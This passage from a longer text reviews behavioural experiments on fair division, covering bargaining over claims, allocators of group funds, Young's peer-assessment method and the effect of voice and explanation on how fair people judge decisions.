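The exam may have encouraged applicants to look for a correct answer, and a division that gives each person equal vitamins looks like one. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar results from people at lectures, including economists. Their study gave no evidence of how respondents would divide real fruit.

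### Mistaken beliefs

In the belief version, the fruits' actual contents are the same for both men. Jones and Smith therefore don't differ in any real way that could justify unequal shares, and 34% of respondents gave each man half of everything. But this equal split overrides the preferences of both men, who would rather Smith had all the avocados and Jones had nine grapefruit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the reply that a conscientious Jones should refuse that exchange because, by Jones's own beliefs, it would cut Smith's intake from 600 milligrams to 300. The difficulty is whether Jones is entitled to protect Smith from beliefs that Jones thinks are wrong.

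To avoid this complication, they also asked about an estate worth $1,000. One heir is convinced it is worth $1,200, the other is convinced it is worth $800, and neither will learn what the other gets. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each heir $500. The other 48% gave the first heir $600 and the second $400, so that each would think he had received half. A formula that uses only the facts can be fair in the sense of giving equal amounts and still seem unfair to an heir who has the facts wrong.

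### Claims that can no longer be paid

*Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2006) studied how people divide a resource when they have already earned claims to it. Two people expected to share 2,490 points according to their performance, but the budget had shrunk to 2,050. In some cases the better performer had a claim of 1,640 points and the other a claim of 850. In others the claims were 1,980 and 510.

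Gächter and Riedl asked 59 students in Vienna what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Other students bargained in pairs for real money. Each pair took a general knowledge quiz, and the winner earned the larger claim. The pair then received their claims in full only if two dice totaled 11 or 12. Otherwise they had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide 2,050 points, and got nothing from the bargaining if they failed.

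| Share of the larger claimant | Claims of 1,640 and 850 | Claims of 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average judgment | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Bargainers' average agreement | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Proportional rule | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Equal awards | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Equal losses | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% |

The Talmud rule gives the same shares as equal losses here.

Outsiders gave the larger claimant about 10 percentage points more when the claims were further apart, compared with about one point among bargainers. The quiz still affected the bargainers' agreements, since in a separate experiment without claims, every pair that agreed split the money equally.

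Gächter and Riedl described the rules to another group and asked for a ranking. The proportional rule came first for 19 of the 29 people who considered the more unequal claims and for 27 of the 31 who considered the others, so its popularity among outsiders is fairly clear. The bargaining averages are less certain because one comes from only 22 agreements and the other from only nine. Nine other pairs failed to agree and lost the whole amount.

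### What a stake changes

Unlike the outsiders, the bargainers had money at stake, and each could veto a deal. By vetoing a deal, a student with a claim of 510 could leave the other with nothing, just as a student with a claim of 1,980 could. That equal threat makes an equal split attractive, whatever either student thinks is fair.

A veto seems to protect people from very small offers. In experiments by Gantner and Oexl (2023), some proposers could divide a surplus without every partner's consent. Once they had some experience, more than a third of these proposers offered at most 10% to partners whose agreement they didn't need. People who had seen such unequal divisions were more likely to propose one themselves.

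A stake in the outcome can change what people sincerely consider fair. In a legal bargaining experiment that Gächter and Riedl cite, pairs of students received the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed what the judge had awarded and wrote down a fair settlement. Those who played the motorcyclist gave higher figures for both, and in such experiments pairs whose judgments were further apart were less likely to settle. When students learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards, so the roles apparently affected how they read the evidence.

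When an organization asks its members to choose a formula, someone who has worked long hours may honestly believe that hours are the right thing to count. Members can judge more impartially if they choose the formula before they know how they will score.

People with a stake in a division don't always favor themselves as much as they can. In *Equity versus Equality*, Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020) found that people who shared a stake with anonymous recipients chose amounts between equity (rewarding people in line with what they contribute) and equality. Those who had met and talked to their recipients divided more equally with them but behaved more selfishly toward outsiders. Konow interprets equity as the rule for impartial judges and equality as the rule people move toward as their relationships become closer. If so, a formula that suits the creditors of a bankrupt firm may seem too impersonal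 to three friends who share a workshop.

### Dividing what a group has produced

*Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods* (Cox and Stoddard, 2023) describes an experiment with groups of five. In each of ten rounds, four members decided how many of their tokens to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which multiplied them. The fifth member, the allocator, then divided the fund among the four. Allocators couldn't take a share, but they earned a bonus equal to a quarter of the fund's value, which gave them an incentive to encourage contributions.

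In some groups, two rich members had 15 tokens each per round and two poor members had five each, and the fund multiplied every token by 2.4. In others, everyone had ten tokens, but the fund multiplied two members' tokens by 3.6 and the other two members' tokens by 1.2. The table gives the average percentage per member of each type. The third column compares members by the fraction of their own tokens they put in.

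| | Produced | Tokens put in | Adjusted for tokens available | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 34.7 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| Poor | 15.3 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| More productive | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| Less productive | 11.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 22.1 |

The rich members produced more than twice as much as the poor ones but received almost the same amount. Where productivity differed, allocators roughly followed the number of tokens each member put in and largely ignored how much the tokens produced. This resembles the principle of equal income for equal effort. It also helps explain why these allocators were much more egalitarian than the outsiders in Vienna. Those outsiders were judging claims that people had earned through performance, while chance determined who was rich or productive in this experiment.

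When endowments were unequal, it isn't clear which principle the allocators had in mind. Over all ten rounds, their decisions were slightly closer to an equal split than to one that rewarded the fraction of tokens each member put in.

Equal division gives selfish members no reason to contribute in this experiment. If the computer splits the fund equally among four people, a token multiplied by 2.4 returns only 0.6 to the person who gives it up. An allocator can instead give each member whatever that member's tokens produced, which makes contributing profitable for everyone. Cox and Stoddard compared groups with allocators to groups whose fund the computer split equally. In one of their analyses, allocators raised the producers' earnings by about 16% of the maximum possible when members were equal, but by only about 8% with unequal endowments and 5% with unequal productivity.

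Producers also seemed to react to how allocators behaved. In groups whose members had equal endowments, earnings were lower when the allocator had previously departed further from rewarding the fraction of tokens each member put in. Cox and Stoddard found no such clear pattern in groups with rich and poor members, perhaps because those members disagreed about what was fair.

### Asking people only about others

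Young (1994), in *Social Justice and Individual Choice*, proposes a way to use people's opinions about fairness without letting them increase their own shares. Each of *n* people gets 1/*n* of the total to divide among the others. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of this amount that person *i* assigns to person *j*, then *j* receives

*x*ⱼ = (1/*n*) × the sum of *r*ᵢⱼ over everyone except *j*.

Suppose a manager, a laborer and a citizen are dividing shares in a formerly state-owned factory. The manager would give two thirds to the laborer and one third to the citizen. The laborer would give half to each of the others, and the citizen would give everything to the manager. The manager then gets 1/2 of the shares, the laborer 2/9 and the citizen 5/18. None of them could have got more by answering differently.

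Young proves that this is the only method that meets four conditions: everyone's opinion counts equally, nobody's answer affects their own share, each share depends only on what people say about that person, and if everyone agrees on the ratio between two people's shares, the method follows it.

Two people can still gain by favoring each other. If the manager and the citizen each assign everything to the other, and the laborer still treats them equally, they get half each and the laborer gets nothing. The method also caps each person's share at (*n* − 1)/*n*, which matters in small groups. It seems best suited to groups whose members have no close allies.

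Young asked one researcher from each of the 14 member countries of an international research institute what the other 13 countries should pay in membership dues. No two answers were the same, but ten researchers thought the United States should pay six times as much as the smallest payer, as it already did. People can disagree less about fairness than expected when they aren't arguing about their own share.

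### Being heard

The experiments above all concern who gets what, but Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether people judge a decision differently if they have had a chance to speak. An experimenter set performance targets for 179 students. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all.

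Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, gave lower ratings, but still higher than those who never spoke.

The advantage of speaking before the decision may come from people's hope of influencing the result. Lind and his coauthors found that a feeling of control explained only part of the effect of speaking. They attribute the rest to people's concern about their standing in a group. Someone who asks for their opinion treats them as members whose views deserve attention, whatever the result.

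The students were discussing a work target, not dividing anything, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about shares. Its result fits with there being fewer complaints in Indonesian villages where neighbors chose who got aid, though the list of recipients also changed there.

A hearing may also improve people's opinion of the office that holds it more than their opinion of what they got. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, *An integrative framework* (1996), notes that a fair procedure matters more than a fair outcome for how people judge the institution, but less for how satisfied they are with the result. A heart patient might come to trust the hospital after a long conversation and still think that the wrong person got the heart.

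### Is a hearing without influence manipulative?

If people accept a bad decision more readily after a hearing that can't change it, an organizer has an easy way to quiet complaints. A welfare office could listen to every family it rejects without ever correcting a score. The families might feel better and be less likely to challenge the office, which would leave them worse off if the scores were wrong.

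One reply is that the effect doesn't depend on deception. The students who spoke after the decision had no reason to think they could change it, yet they considered the process fairer. Being listened to can be valuable in itself, as it is for a bereaved family at an inquiry. Objections may also help the organizer improve the rule for the next group.

This is a good defense of a hearing whose limits are clear to everyone. It doesn't justify pretending that a decision is still open, or holding a hearing instead of correcting mistakes. If Dewi's family lost its aid because an enumerator recorded the wrong number of children, listening to them doesn't help unless someone also checks the number.

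Attribute-based rules make it easier for an organizer to listen to what people want without using it to set their shares, so the rule remains strategy-proof. Appeals about the facts can change people's shares, because correcting an error makes the rule work as intended. But these appeals also give people another chance to submit false evidence, so someone has to check that evidence.

### Explanation and appeal

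Several experiments have tested what makes a decision seem fairer when a computer applies the rule. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about an automated decision on a loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. People who felt better informed or thought the procedure fairer also tended to rate the decision as fairer overall. Human oversight of the system had no detectable effect. People may therefore care more about being able to challenge the result than about whether a human is involved.

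Explaining a division can also make it seem less fair to some people. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), groups divided goods with a fair-division algorithm. Telling people which fairness properties the algorithm guaranteed didn't make its divisions seem fairer. Showing them how everyone's inputs led to the result raised some people's ratings and lowered others', as an explanation can reveal an inequality that someone hadn't noticed. Letting the group adjust the division together afterwards consistently helped.

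That algorithm asked people for their preferences, so it was not attribute-based. Letting people adjust the division might help even more under a rule that never asks, because Ann and Ben could swap their apples and pears. If every change needs the consent of everyone it affects, nobody has to accept less than the formula gave them. In an open discussion, though, confident people may talk others out of their shares. In an earlier experiment by Lee and Baykal, people on average considered divisions reached by discussion fairer than those made by an algorithm, but this depended partly on how much power they had in the group.

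Explaining a formula can also make it easier to manipulate, as in the Nairobi phone experiment. A welfare office could reduce this risk by showing each family the facts it has recorded about them, but not the weights the formula gives those facts. Dewi could then correct the number of children, but she still wouldn't know whether her family missed out on the money because of the refrigerator or the motorbike.
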